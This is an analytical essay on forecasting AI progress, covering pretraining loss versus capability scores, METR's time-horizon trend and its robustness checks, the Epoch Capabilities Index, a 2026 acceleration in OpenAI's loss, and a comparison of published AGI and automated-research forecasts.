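Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparently sudden gains in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. If researchers give credit for each correct step, the improvement looks gradual. A forecaster can therefore watch the steps improve long before the model completes the task. But an employer who needs the whole task done will still see a sudden change, and for many jobs nobody knows what the steps are or how reliable each has to be.

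Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's figures that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This may be slightly unfair, since OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems. But it is true of the abilities people care most about, such as original research.

Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

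| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, but o3 is much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Over the same period, OpenAI's models rose by about 27 points on Epoch AI's index, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have wrongly thought progress had nearly stopped.

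A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite.

### Extending a trend in ability

Forecasters can avoid having to infer ability from loss by extending a trend in ability itself. The best-known example is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the time people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes.

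Understanding AI compares GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could do tasks of around three hours. That is 5,400 times as long, or 12.4 doublings in the six and a half years between the two models, so the time horizon (the length of task a model can do) doubled about every six months. But the pace has not been steady. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* notes that several 2025 models reached task lengths one to three months sooner than METR had predicted. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR later estimated that the horizon of recent models was doubling every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

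The choice of doubling time makes a large difference. Both columns start from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025.

| Task length for a person | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | October 2027 | September 2026 |
| One working month (160 hours) | December 2028 | April 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Early 2031 | May 2028 |

We can check these against METR's May 2026 result, a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% reliability. If the 50% horizon is about four times as long, it was about 12 hours and had doubled twice in nine months. That rate is closer to the fast column than the slow one.

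*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans took to complete the tasks, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, an error that large would move every date in the table by about four months. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary programmer.

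The other study, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), raises a more serious problem. It analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth may have been easier than it looked. This can't explain the recent pace, since the leading models are now well past 30 minutes.

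The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests. Indexes of this kind estimate each model's ability θ and each question's difficulty d together, using the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d))),

where k sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

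Suppose k is 0.2 and a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly. A year's progress of 14 points would raise that chance to 94%, and a second year's would raise it to 99.6%. The formula treats the two years as equal gains in ability by convention. A straight line on this scale therefore doesn't prove that the underlying ability grows at a constant rate, and no score on the scale means that a model is as capable as a person.

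The trend line did give a fair short-term forecast. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 in June 2026, so the trend predicted about 168 for early November. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record that month at 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The forecast was about five months behind, which is close enough for planning but still a large error for a claim that nothing had changed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at the company have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Within that range, progress that used to take a year would now take between four and nine months. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the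 increase. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A less dramatic explanation is that each company sped up once, at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both increases, Anthropic's need not be the start of a continuing acceleration. The industry-wide trend doesn't show this pattern because it follows whichever company is ahead.

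### A trend that broke in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the models had not seen in training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

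At the old rate, the loss would have fallen by less than 0.02 in the nine months from February to November. At the new rate it fell by almost 0.12, as much as in five years of the old trend. A scaling law predicts that if computation grows by the same factor every year, the loss will fall by less each year. So either computation grew much faster, or researchers found better methods or data, or something is wrong with the measurement.

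METR now puts the ratio at four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast, but it would not by itself produce a break in February 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

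One explanation for a real break comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the long-run rate is the average over the whole period, about 0.045 a year, and the recent pace will not last. A further fall of 0.1 would take about eight months at the recent rate, a little over two years at the average rate, and four and a half years at the old rate.

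Anthropic's figures give gw's account some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic may therefore have had less of a backlog to catch up on. If AI research assistants were the main cause, we might expect a similar speed-up at both companies, though they could have benefited at different times.

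The break in the loss did not appear in Epoch AI's index or in METR's similar one. METR's researchers raise the possibility that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that using it well raises scores on the indexes but does not affect the loss. So even a forecaster who predicted the loss correctly could have been wrong about what the models would be able to do.

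### What current forecasts are dating

Several prominent forecasts fall within a few years of one another, but they are about different events. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis has proposed a far harder test, which very few people could pass. The system would have to come up with general relativity knowing only what people knew in 1911.

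Others give dates for the automation of AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

| Source | What would have to happen | Date |
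|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, extending recent progress | AI research improves AI without depending on people | By late 2027 |
| Legg | AI does the mental tasks an ordinary person can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | AI works as an AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human mental abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Kwa, in METR's *Notes* | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
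| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

The 2032 and 2047 dates could both be right, because an AI could do nearly all AI research while robots still failed at physical tasks such as handling dishes. The dates also represent different things. Legg gives a probability, OpenAI has set a goal, and Mowshowitz describes what happens if a trend continues. The survey is also three years old.

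Hassabis and Legg know more than almost anyone about what their systems can do, but both have worked towards AGI for most of their careers, and neither gets quick feedback on forecasts of when it will arrive. Their predicted dates are better evidence about how much test results will improve in the next year or two than about when a machine will be able to do everything a person can.

Defining the event precisely removes only some of the disagreement. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open in early December 2026, and a proof that the answer is no would leave little room for argument about whether it had happened. After the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a related but easier problem, Aaronson wrote in November that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*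 (2026), his fellow complexity theorist Lance Fortnow responded to the same run of results by standing by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." Fortnow sees no good approach to the problem, while Aaronson in effect expects one to turn up soon, and we can't tell from any trend line which of them is right.
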